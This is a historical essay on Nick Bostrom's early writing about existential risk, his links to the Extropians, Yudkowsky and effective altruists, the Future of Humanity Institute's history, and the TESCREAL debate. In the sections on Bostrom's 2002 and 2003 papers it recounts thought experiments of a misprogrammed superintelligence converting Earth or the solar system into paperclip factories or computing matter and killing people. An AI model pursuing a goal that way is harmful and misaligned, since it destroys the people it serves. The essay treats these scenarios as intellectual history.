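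- **Shrieks:** some posthuman world comes about, but it contains only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses what people value.

Bostrom listed eleven kinds of bang in rough order of probability, as a basis for discussion. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, then nuclear war, then the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. Superintelligence also appeared among the shrieks, either taking over and carrying out faulty goals or carrying out goals that a small group chose to suit themselves. He thought a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human ability was extremely unlikely.

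In 2002, Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%, a figure that covers every cause and not AI alone. Although he believed in AI risk, he considered superintelligence one of the technologies most worth promoting and recommended developing it early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point, and that it could help them with other dangers, for example by speeding up work on defences against nanotechnology.

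The paper's first audiences were mostly enthusiasts for future technology. Bostrom presented an early version in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology. On 12 May, Bostrom (2001) offered the Extropians list a "presentable version" in a message titled *Existential Risks*, and warned anyone going to Transvision, a transhumanist conference in Berlin, that he would be giving the same paper there. The paper came out in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the new name of the World Transhumanist Association's *Journal of Transhumanism*. The journal was peer-reviewed, and Bostrom thanked several anonymous referees.

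### The papers of 2003

By 2003 Bostrom was writing about the ethics of AI. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he called superintelligence "the most important invention ever made", much as Good had called it the last invention people would need to make. He asked what motives a superintelligence should have, and whether people should hurry its development or slow it down. The paper first appeared in a conference volume on decision-making in humans and machines.

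In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom named the main risk as a failure to give the machine "the supergoal of philanthropy". Its creators might build it to serve only themselves or make a mistake. His example was the paperclip maximizer, which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Ough (2025) quotes the passage in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book about people who work on global dangers.

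*Astronomical Waste*, also from 2003, has much less to do with AI. Bostrom published it in *Utilitas*, a journal for philosophers interested in utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much well-being as possible. If humanity could one day fill other star systems with happy lives, every year of delay in developing the technology would waste a huge number of them. Bostrom argued that utilitarians should still put safety ahead of speed, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it, as much as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of immediate extinction.

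He had left a related question open in the 2002 paper. Many transhumanists hoped to live long enough to become posthuman themselves. For them, a safe transition that came 80 years late could itself be a disaster, because almost everyone now alive would have died by then. *Astronomical Waste* gives a utilitarian answer to that worry, and readers can follow it without any connection to transhumanism.

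### Whom Bostrom thanked and cited

By the end of 2002 Bostrom had cited Yudkowsky in print and thanked one of his colleagues, so the network's influence is most in doubt for Bostrom's first three papers. The table groups the people he thanked in those papers by their known connections at the time.

| Paper | People thanked | Extropians | Singularity Institute | Academics with no known tie to either | Others |
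|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Predictions from Philosophy?* | 23 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *Existential Risks* | 19 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 12 |

The six Extropians in the first paper are Chislenko, Dai, Drexler, Finney, Hanson and Sandberg. The ten academics include Nancy Cartwright and Colin Howson, who taught philosophy at the London School of Economics, and the Oxford moral philosopher Derek Parfit. In the second paper Bostrom thanked only Finney, Hanson, Sandberg and two others, Carl Feynman and Peter McCluskey, for comments.

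Among the people Bostrom thanked in *Existential Risks*, Hanson is the only well-documented Extropian, and Brian Atkins is the only one from the Singularity Institute. Bostrom did not thank Yudkowsky. He thanked academics including Peter Singer and the Yale philosopher Keith DeRose, and also mentioned discussions with Bill Joy, whose warning about new technologies had reached the SL4 list in 2000.

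The Extropian counts are minimums, because "Others" includes Pearce and several people whose connections are unclear, some of whom probably read the list. Bostrom revised *Predictions from Philosophy?* in October 1997 and again on 19 September 1998, near the end of the Extropians' debate about Vinge. The surviving text mentions a conference from the summer of 1997 and the World Transhumanist Association, neither of which could have been in a draft finished that April. He may also have added some of the thanks when revising.

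The works he cited come from a wider range of people.

| Paper | Works cited | Bostrom's own | By Extropians | By Yudkowsky | By everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Predictions from Philosophy?* | 55 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 46 |
| *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (dated citations in the text) | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| *Existential Risks* | 104 | 15 | 12 | 1 | 76 |

Excluding Bostrom's own work, Extropians and Yudkowsky account for about one in nine of the works cited in the first paper and one in seven in the third. Hanson alone contributed eight of the twelve Extropian items in *Existential Risks*, including the collected debate on Vinge. In the second paper, eight of the eleven works cited concern how brains function and learn. Bostrom therefore drew his evidence for that paper largely from neuroscientists, although the comments he received on it came largely from the list.

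These totals can mislead, because a paper on many subjects may depend on the network for only one of them. When Bostrom discussed the danger from superintelligence in 2002, he cited eight works. Three are by Moravec, and the others are by Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom himself and the participants in Hanson's debate. None is by the academic philosophers he thanked. The network's influence was strong in the paragraph on AI, though it looks slight across all 104 references.

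### The academic and transhumanist sources

Bostrom's interest in human extinction has a clear academic source in the Canadian philosopher John Leslie, who wrote *The End of the World* (1996). The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised the doomsday argument in the 1980s, and Leslie developed it. Bostrom explained it in 1997 with two urns. One contains ten numbered balls and the other a million, but nobody knows which is which. Someone draws ball number 7 from the left urn. The chance of drawing it is 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in a million from the large one, so the left urn is now 100,000 times more likely to be the small one than the large one.

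Carter and Leslie applied the same reasoning to people in order of birth. About 60 billion people had been born before the reader of Bostrom's paper. A place that early in the order is much more likely if there will ever be 100 billion people than if there will be many trillions, so taking it into account should make extinction seem nearer. The argument doesn't depend on any particular cause of extinction, and a person could accept it without having heard of superintelligence.

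Bostrom changed his mind about the doomsday argument more than once. In 1997 he wrote that he used to think it was flawed but was no longer certain, and in 1999 he published an article on it in *Mind*, a leading philosophy journal. By 2002 he thought it might be sound in theory but did not apply to humanity's actual situation. Leslie still supplied much of the groundwork for *Existential Risks*. Bostrom called Leslie's book excellent and cited it in six places, on topics including plutonium, asteroids and the ethics of extinction, but not on superintelligence.

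Utilitarian ethics gave Bostrom a reason to treat extinction as worse than other disasters. In *Existential Risks* he argued that the harm of extinction is much greater if one counts the welfare of future generations. He proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He also complained that people waste moral effort on "feel-good projects" instead of work with the best chance of fixing the worst problems. Anand made much the same complaint about charity on the SL4 wiki, as did the effective altruists later.

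Bostrom's ideas about how the world might end came largely from transhumanists and their favourite authors. Drexler's books were his main source on nanotechnology, and Moravec's estimate of the brain's power was central to his 1998 paper. His definition of existential risk is also partly transhumanist. He took the term "posthuman" from the *Transhumanist FAQ*, and under his definition a comfortable society that never developed beyond present human abilities would have suffered an existential disaster. Someone who wanted humanity to survive more or less as it is would probably have defined existential risk differently.

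The two traditions are hard to separate. Bostrom got the idea of the "Great Filter" from Hanson, who was both an economist and an Extropian. It is the hypothesis that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a space-faring civilisation is extremely improbable. If that step lies ahead of humanity, most civilisations like ours die out. Bostrom used this idea and the doomsday argument, which he had learned from Leslie, to estimate the chance of extinction.

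Bostrom's education could also have led him to think about machines cleverer than people. According to Ough, he studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI at the University of Gothenburg, then took postgraduate degrees that included computational neuroscience. The New Yorker's profile of him, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, instead traces his later book on superintelligence to ideas he encountered when he became a transhumanist. The papers support the magazine's account of his ideas about AI, but his concern with extinction came at least as much from Leslie.

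### Did the 2002 passage come from Yudkowsky?

In his paragraph on badly programmed superintelligence, Bostrom imagined people asking the machine to solve a mathematical problem. It turned the solar system into a calculating device and killed the person who asked. Yudkowsky had described almost the same disaster in *Creating Friendly AI*. He called it the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", after an unproved conjecture about prime numbers.

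| | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (June 2001) | Bostrom, *Existential Risks* (March 2002) |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Solve a mathematical problem |
| What the AI does | Converts the solar system into computing material | Turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device |
| Who dies | Humanity, so nobody is left to receive the proof | The person who asked the question |
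| The makers' mistake | They turn one of their subgoals into the AI's supergoal | They raise a subgoal to the status of a supergoal |
| How seriously to take it | Only "sheer gibbering stupidity" would cause this version | Fourth on a list of possible causes of sudden extinction |

A subgoal is a means to another goal, while a supergoal is wanted for its own sake. A mathematician usually wants a proof in order to tell someone about it, so the proof is a subgoal. A machine with the proof as its only supergoal has no reason to keep anyone alive to hear it.

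Judging by the dates, Bostrom could have borrowed the passage. Version 0.9 of Yudkowsky's work began circulating among transhumanists on 18 April 2001. Bostrom gave his talk in Palo Alto that month and shared his draft on 12 May. He cited "Friendly AI 0.9" at the end of the paragraph, probably between mid-April and mid-June, since version 1.0 replaced version 0.9 on 15 June. The example was probably already in version 0.9, because Yudkowsky's list of later changes does not include it.

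Bostrom's vocabulary changed as well. In 1997 he wrote about a machine's "ultimate goal", but in his 2002 paper he used "supergoal", one of Yudkowsky's favourite terms. An appendix to that paper cites Yudkowsky for the phrase "friendly superintelligence". In 2003 Bostrom wrote of a "supergoal of philanthropy", combining Yudkowsky's term with a word Bostrom had used in 1997 for a machine's possible motives.

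Even so, the example may not have been Yudkowsky's own. Early in *Creating Friendly AI*, he has an imaginary sceptic use it, which suggests people were already using it in arguments. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says the idea possibly originated with Marvin Minsky, in slightly different words. If so, Minsky would be a common source for Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Bostrom had cited two of Minsky's articles in 1997, but for other points.

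The order of events in April is also uncertain. Yudkowsky had put unfinished chapters online in January without linking to them, and Bostrom may have described the example in Palo Alto before or after reading version 0.9. Bostrom could also have influenced Yudkowsky. The surviving copy of *Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky released in June 2001, lists Bostrom's paper in its references with the date 2002. An editor evidently updated the references later, so Yudkowsky may originally have cited the draft.

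Bostrom most likely took the diagnosis of the mistake from Yudkowsky, and probably the example too, and gave him credit. The texts do not show that he took the worry itself from Yudkowsky. His 1998 park-bench example already involved a machine that consumes all matter for a worthless purpose, and he defended the point behind it against Yudkowsky that December. The new parts in 2002 were the mathematical problem and the explanation of how well-meaning people could give a machine such a purpose.

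Bostrom and Yudkowsky also used the example for different ends. Yudkowsky thought that a machine built to his design, if clever enough to rebuild the solar system, would be clever enough to notice that doing so was unfriendly. If such mistakes were a serious problem, he expected many harmless ones to appear in the laboratory first. Bostrom left out these reassurances and presented the same story as a plausible way for humanity to die out. Whatever he borrowed from Yudkowsky, he did not adopt his judgement of the risk.

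### The papers and their author under the four rules

The four rules can put a paper and its author in different places.

| | Name | Institutional | Conversation | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Predictions from Philosophy?* | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| *Existential Risks* | Outside | Outside, unless the World Transhumanist Association counts | Inside | Inside |
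| *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | Outside | Outside | Probably inside | Inside |
| *Astronomical Waste* | Outside | Outside | Doubtful | Partly inside |
| Bostrom himself, 1997 to 2003 | Outside | Outside, unless the World Transhumanist Association counts | Inside | Inside |

The name boundary excludes all of Bostrom's early papers, since neither label existed yet. Under the institutional boundary, the main doubt is whether to count the association Bostrom co-founded, whose journal published *Existential Risks*. Atkins's comments on a draft were not a formal tie, and universities paid Bostrom's salary.

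The conversation boundary includes Bostrom throughout, but not necessarily everything he wrote. He had been on the Extropians list since 1995, and Ough describes Yudkowsky as a frequent correspondent. His article on the doomsday argument in *Mind* continued a debate among philosophers, and he would have had to answer the same objections even if he had never heard of the Extropians. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* falls more clearly inside the boundary. It appeared in an academic journal, but at least three of the five people he thanked for comments were Extropians.

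*Predictions from Philosophy?* has ties to both academic philosophy and transhumanism. Bostrom wrote it to persuade philosophers that they could do useful work on the future, and he thanked more academics than Extropians. But at the end of its section on transhumanism, he suggested that readers might do the most good by making their work relevant to transhumanist goals, and he recommended the World Transhumanist Association as a place to start.

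### How a paper can borrow and still contribute

The Extropians had discussed most of the dangers in *Existential Risks*, and Bostrom tried out his draft on them. The paper depended on those conversations, but its analysis was largely his own. The definition, the four groups and Maxipok were substantial additions. He also asked why people neglect such risks, and answered partly with economics. Protection from extinction benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so markets tend to supply too little of it.

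These additions justify giving Bostrom separate credit, and they are why some later writers date the whole field from this paper. However, his view of the danger from AI does not count as independent of Yudkowsky's. The two had been exchanging arguments about it for more than three years, and Bostrom referred readers to Yudkowsky's work for further analysis. Bostrom's case that extinction would be uniquely bad depends much less on the list, since he could have built most of that case from Leslie, Parfit and the economics of public goods.

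## Was the Future of Humanity Institute inside the network when it opened in 2005?

Bostrom came to Oxford in 2003 on a two-year postdoctoral fellowship, and by the time it ended he was running the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and its funding came from a donor with no known connection to the Extropians list. But Bostrom and one of the first researchers he hired had both spent years on that list.

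### James Martin's gift

James Martin was an IT entrepreneur who wrote more than 100 books, many about the future. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that Martin saw the 21st century as "make or break", with many connected problems. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift it had ever received. Oxford used the money to create the James Martin 21st Century School, a group of research institutes that later became the Oxford Martin School.

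Bostrom heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, an Australian philosopher who shared his interest in human enhancement. According to Ough, Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office. People at the institute used to tell a more dramatic story, in which Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors and won him over by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. Martin died in 2013 and can't confirm it. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when, and he denies that there was a single turning point.

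Martin and Bostrom knew each other. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* mentions a documentary that Martin produced in 2006, in which Bostrom appeared. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a fellowship from 2005 to 2006 at another Oxford institute named after Martin.

The first grant was enough to pay a few people for three years. With extensions, it came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2% of the sum Martin gave in 2005. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of the School's direct funding to 2012, although a related programme under Bostrom received another £1.2 million from it over the next two years.

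No organisation in the network could have paid for the Future of Humanity Institute. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, a bulletin for supporters of the Singularity Institute, asked donors to match $10,000 in gifts towards "a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky". The Future of Humanity Institute was therefore financially independent of the network, however much Bostrom drew on its ideas.

### The neighbours in practical ethics

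Savulescu had founded the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in 2003, and Bostrom's institute shared the centre's offices in Littlegate House for the first few years. Martin's money also supported Savulescu's Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences, which studied questions raised by stem cells, cloning and genetics. The University of Oxford's *Institute for Science and Ethics* dates the start of Martin funding for work on these questions to June 2005, the month Bostrom's institute opened.

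The Future of Humanity Institute and the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences ran a weekly seminar for graduates. The program's *BEP Newsletter* for June 2006 called Bostrom's institute its "fellow James Martin Project" and announced that term's seminar topics, which included the moral status of the embryo, cognitive enhancement, and neuroscience and moral psychology. On 4 October 2006 the two projects held a party at St Cross College to welcome Martin and thank the people who had helped start them. The newsletter's next issue reported that Bostrom had joined Savulescu and seven other philosophers that autumn in a reading group on a forthcoming book by Derek Parfit.

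Bostrom's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. The Oxford researchers concentrated on ways to improve thinking and memory. In August 2006, for example, Sandberg and Savulescu presented two papers at a bioethics congress. One argued that people had misread the evidence for a link between intelligence and unhappiness. The other compared genetic enhancement with foods a pregnant woman can eat to affect her child's later mental ability.

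Money was part of the reason. Sandberg writes that the staff produced the "deliverables" the grant required while trying to protect time for the questions that interested them more. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt strong pressure to publish work that other academics would recognise. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers and five books.

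The institute studied human extinction from the start, but much of this work had nothing to do with AI. In December 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark published a short paper in *Nature* on disasters that could destroy the Earth. The planet's long survival doesn't by itself show that such disasters are rare, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. Bostrom and Tegmark corrected for this bias to put an upper limit on the risk.

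Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand, who joined the institute in December 2006, later wrote about safety studies of particle accelerators. A study might put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion when there is a one in a thousand chance of a serious mistake in its reasoning. The reported figure is then a poor guide to the real risk, which depends mostly on how likely a disaster would be if the reasoning were wrong. Philosophers and physicists could have worked on both problems without any contact with the Extropians.

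### Ties from the transhumanist years

Bostrom was still active in transhumanist organisations when he was looking for money. He chaired the World Transhumanist Association, and in 2004 he and James Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that, like Hughes, supported new technology and social equality.

He also became an adviser to the Singularity Institute. This is usually dated to about 2004, but there is little evidence from the time. Emerson mentions Bostrom in the May 2004 bulletin only as the association's chair and a speaker at its conference in Toronto that August. The positions listed in Bostrom's CV do not include the role, although people often leave out unpaid advisory work. He may have taken it on later in 2004 or afterwards.

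The bulletin does show other links. The Singularity Institute sponsored the Toronto conference, so it had a formal tie with Bostrom's association by then. Its policy was not to start any project with "a major potential for existential risk" until it had proved that the result would be good for humanity. Bostrom had defined "existential risk" two years earlier, so the people around Yudkowsky were using his term before the Oxford institute existed.

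The same bulletin printed an endorsement from Sandberg, then science director of a group called Eudoxa. He called the Singularity Institute's research "a bold attempt" to explore the limits of intelligence, and praised the organisation as one of the few studying how to design a system's motivations. Fourteen months later, in July 2005, he travelled to Oxford for a job interview with Bostrom's institute.

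Bostrom and Sandberg had known each other's work on the Extropians list for years, but Bostrom could not simply appoint a friend. Sandberg had to explain his neuroscience to staff of the Faculty of Philosophy, and he also told them about his web design skills. He started work in January 2006 and lodged with Bostrom in Parfit's house. Timelines lists three other research fellows who joined that year, Rebecca Roache, Nicholas Shackel and Hillerbrand, none with a known connection to the Extropians.

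### Overcoming Bias

The institute's first important collaboration with the future rationalist community was the blog Overcoming Bias. Timelines says that Robin Hanson started it on 20 November 2006 and that the institute seems to have supported it. Sandberg counts the launch as part of the institute's outreach. Both accounts can be true, since Hanson was a research associate at the institute and could have run the blog with its backing.

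An early copy of Overcoming Bias lists 21 contributors. Bostrom, Sandberg, Roache and Shackel all worked at the institute or joined it within weeks of the launch. At least five of the 21 had been on the Extropians list: Bostrom, Sandberg, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Hal Finney. Guy Kahane, a philosopher from Savulescu's programme, was also a contributor. Bostrom, Roache, Shackel and Kahane were also four of the nine people in the Parfit reading group that autumn.

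This matters more than Bostrom's friendship with Sandberg, because it put people with no known transhumanist past in the same forum as Yudkowsky. It does not show that Roache or Shackel read what he wrote there. But the institute had supported the project around which the rationalists gathered, and it also sponsored LessWrong when that site opened in 2009. LessWrong Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* describes the institute as an "affiliate" of both.

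### The conference and book of 2008

From 17 to 20 July 2008, the institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. AI was one of several topics, and Yudkowsky spoke there. The LessWrong post *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports* describes an informal survey in which participants guessed the chances of various disasters before 2100. The day after the conference, the institute helped run a workshop on the same risks for people interested in government policy.

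That September, Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. Its subjects included asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters, one on the errors of judgement that distort thinking about catastrophes and one on AI as both a danger and a possible help against other dangers.

This was a large step towards academic respectability for Yudkowsky, who had no university post or degree. Ough sees similar significance in a later chapter on the ethics of AI that Yudkowsky wrote with Bostrom. The earlier book is weaker evidence that the institute had joined the network. Editors routinely commission chapters from people outside their own circle, and sharing a book with Yudkowsky did not make the contributors on asteroids rationalists. The institute's support for Overcoming Bias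 is better evidence of a formal tie because it was a continuing commitment.

### When AI became a main subject

Sandberg calls AI "a major focus since the earliest days" of the institute, but elsewhere he writes that when Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, members had discussed the danger of AI for years but had not yet made it a core part of their academic research. At the founding, Bostrom named three lines of work: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for thinking about large questions.

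Bostrom's publications fit the later date. His CV lists 20 journal papers from 2005 to 2008, and only two mention AI or artificial minds in their titles. One of those two is a reprint of his 2003 paper on the ethics of AI. Of the seven journal papers from 2012 to 2014, four mention AI or artificial agents in their titles. Titles are a crude measure, but the change is large.

The institute turned to AI in stages. The chapter on AI in Bostrom's book soon outgrew the rest, and eventually became *Superintelligence* (2014). By 2010 the institute was winding down its work on cognitive enhancement, because the staff had come to think it would matter less over the following years than catastrophic risks and AI. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference explicitly about AI. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the new AI company DeepMind, and an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*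 circulated among the participants. The institute's first technical researchers on AI safety were Stuart Armstrong, hired in September 2011, and Daniel Dewey, hired in 2012.

Ough connects the change with the end in the early 2010s of an "AI winter", a period of little progress and interest. The end of the winter may explain why the work grew so quickly afterwards, but it came too late to explain why the work began. Bostrom had started the book by 2009, three years before a neural network's success at recognising images persuaded many researchers that the field was progressing again.

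The network may have somewhat influenced the timing of Bostrom's book. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about "foom" on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, shortly before Bostrom started writing it. But he had been interested in superintelligence since at least 1997, and the book gave him a reason to return to the subject. The old conversation explains his interest better than any particular debate on the blog.

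### Toby Ord and the effective altruists

Toby Ord connected the institute with effective altruism before the movement had a name, since he was already working there when he proposed Giving What We Can. In 2009 he spent five hours discussing how to give well with a graduate student called Will Crouch, now William MacAskill, and they then set up the charity together.

Ord's two roles involved different subjects at first. At the institute he worked on human enhancement and on how to judge very small risks of disaster, while Giving What We Can asked its members to fight poverty. The fact that he held both roles is good evidence that the institute and the early effective altruists were in contact, but not that they shared a concern about AI.

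It also does not make the institute a member of their movement, just as a university does not join a charity's network when one of its lecturers starts the charity. A joint project would be better evidence. The first clear one was the Global Priorities Project, which the Centre for Effective Altruism launched in January 2014 with Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the institute among its key members. In 2016 the institute recruited MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves to start a joint research programme with the Centre on effective altruism.

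Large sums from effective-altruist funders came later still. Sandberg divides the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016 as follows:

| Source | Share | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 60% | The original grant and a programme on future technology |
| Amlin, an insurance company | 20% | Research on risks shared across the insurance industry |
| Private donors | 20% | General support and some additional funding for the technology programme |

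The percentages appear to leave out research grants, such as the EU's money for ENHANCE. Some of the private donors may have been effective altruists or LessWrong readers, but the institute's report for 2008 to 2009 leaves three philanthropists unnamed, so their connections are unknown. Someone from the institute complained on LessWrong that a lack of unrestricted donations forced it to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work.

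Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, gave the institute about $116,000 in September 2016 for work on biological risks, then £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Together the two large grants were about six times what the Martin School had given, though much of the second went unspent because the faculty restricted hiring. All of these grants came too late to bear on whether the institute was inside the network in 2005, 2008 or even 2012.

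### Ideas in both directions

Sandberg describes "substantial cross-pollination" between the institute and effective altruism. He writes that the movement took up existential risk and other ideas from the institute, and in return encouraged it to choose research topics where its work would make the greatest difference compared with what would happen otherwise. He was there throughout, but he wrote this in 2024, gives few dates for the exchange, and warns that his account is not unbiased.

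The dates support the first half of his statement. Bostrom published his main arguments about extinction in 2002 and 2003, before the institute opened, and its staff developed them in the following years. Most early effective altruists started with poverty and became interested in existential risk later. They could have read Bostrom's papers without the institute, but Ord worked there, and it gave other members of the movement somewhere to discuss the subject.

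The second half is harder to confirm, because the institute was choosing its topics in a similar way well before Giving What We Can existed. In the institute's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom wrote that it concentrated on questions where new insights "would bring the greatest payoff" for humanity's ability to navigate its future. Sandberg himself recalls that one of the earliest discussions was about how to set research priorities.

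Effective altruists may have made the institute more systematic about this. Ord, for example, compared health programmes in poor countries and found that the best did many times more good for the same money, so a careless choice could lose 99% of the possible benefit. A researcher who took that result seriously might become much stricter about choosing what to study. But utilitarian ethics had led Bostrom to a similar view by 2002, and it influenced Ord too, so some of the apparent exchange between them may come from this common source.

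The institute was therefore a source of effective altruism first, and only gradually became a member. It was both a source and a member of the rationalist community, because it supported Overcoming Bias from the start, supplying ideas while helping to build the community.

### The verdicts for 2005, 2008 and 2012

| Rule | 2005 | 2008 | 2012 | Reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name boundary | Outside | Outside | Outside | None. Both labels existed by 2012, and Ord had helped to found the Centre for Effective Altruism, but the institute kept its own description |
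| Institutional boundary | Outside | Inside | Inside | The institute began supporting Overcoming Bias in 2006. Its sponsorship of LessWrong from 2009 made the tie stronger |
| Conversation boundary | Inside | Inside | Inside | None, though by 2008 the conversation included staff who had not been Extropians |
| Idea boundary | Inside | Inside | Inside | None, though the main subject shifted from enhancement to AI |

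Placing the institute outside the network in 2005 is the least certain verdict. If Bostrom was already advising the Singularity Institute, he was inside the network, but he held that post personally and it did not commit Oxford to anything. There was little difference between Bostrom and his own institute in June 2005, however, because its first researchers had not yet started work. A historian who treats the institute as little more than its director could reasonably place it inside.

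Dating the institute's entry into the network to 2008 depends on counting Overcoming Bias as one of the network's organisations, although it was only a group blog. A stricter historian might choose 2009, when LessWrong began. Both dates are before the name "effective altruism" was in use and before the institute had a technical researcher on AI safety.

If the network is defined by who was in conversation with whom, the institute was inside it in 2005, because Bostrom had been discussing superintelligence with Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky for years. This definition gives the clearest answer for that year, but it fits the institute's early output less well, since much of that work answered questions from bioethicists. Defining the network by shared ideas would include the institute's work on enhancement, but for the same reason it would also include Savulescu, who was then writing about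 embryos and doping in sport.

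## Why do published histories place the edge differently?

People who write the network's history rarely state a rule for who belonged to it, but their starting dates and examples usually reveal one. Luke Muehlhauser wrote a history of the worry about AI in 2012, while he was running the Singularity Institute. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divided the academic study of existential risk into three waves. Gebru and Torres (2024) argued that seven ideologies behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, belong together. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) described several overlapping communities merging into one. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of this community who now criticises it, co-wrote two of the four accounts.

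| Account | Where the story starts | What joins people together | Closest rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser | 1991 or 2000, after a long prehistory | Taking part in online discussion | Conversation boundary | To inform readers before a series on strategy |
| Beard and Torres | 2002 | Shared definitions, values and methods | Idea boundary | To explain a field and help it stay coherent |
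| Gebru and Torres | Late 1980s | Overlapping membership and a shared vision of the future | Idea boundary, with some use of conversation | To trace the drive towards AGI back to eugenics |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Early 2000s | Shared values and ways of producing knowledge | Between the conversation and institutional boundaries | To explain how the community's ideas gained influence |

All four stories start before December 2011, so none of these writers treats the vote on a name as the beginning.

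### The TESCREAL bundle

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In his modern version of cosmism, Ben Goertzel looks forward to uploaded minds spreading through space and re-engineering it. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

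Torres coined the acronym to make a paper easier to write. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation from 2023, Torres gave the example of Bostrom. Introducing him properly meant explaining his ties to nearly every movement on the list, and many other people in the paper also needed introductions. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, had wanted to write about the influence of eugenics on the pursuit of AGI but found it "impossible to get to the point".

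Torres claimed a closer connection between the ideologies than an abbreviation needs, since an abbreviation can simply list things that often come up together. In the 2023 Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres described the ideologies as "a single entity extended across time" and compared them to suburbs that have spread until they have no clear borders.

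Torres groups the movements together mainly on the grounds that the same individuals shaped several of them, their communities overlapped, and each new ideology arose from earlier ones. The movements' members also share a vision of immortal posthumans spreading through space, with superintelligent AI as the most direct way to get there. Torres connects the movements to eugenics through transhumanism. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres also quotes a passage in which Bostrom considered whether humanity might become "less brainy but more fertile" if intellectually talented people had fewer children. Bostrom went on to note that IQ scores had in fact been rising.

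The overlap between the Extropians and the rationalists is well documented, since four participants in the 1998 debate about the singularity later wrote for Overcoming Bias. The claim of descent is weaker for effective altruism. Torres describes it as what happens when rationalists turn to ethics, but GiveWell and Giving What We Can both grew out of questions about charity.

Torres also defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways in the same article. The first definition is a person who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, which means at least four. The second is anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". An effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and posts about probability on LessWrong would meet the second definition without having any opinion on superintelligence.

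In a simplified guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, Globaia says that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes all of them, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to them. Globaia places the Extropy Institute, the World Transhumanist Association and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute under transhumanism. That label fits the Future of Humanity Institute's early work on enhancement better than its work on particle accelerators or the ethics of giving.

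### Brennan's objection

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the idea can help outsiders follow arguments in Silicon Valley, such as the one between Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to end in human extinction. Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history, and blames people who want to delay it for the deaths it could have prevented.

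They still agree that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections, equal laws and the right to criticise leaders. Somebody could explain these shared beliefs as liberal democracy, but the peasant still wouldn't know what either party wanted to do about taxes.

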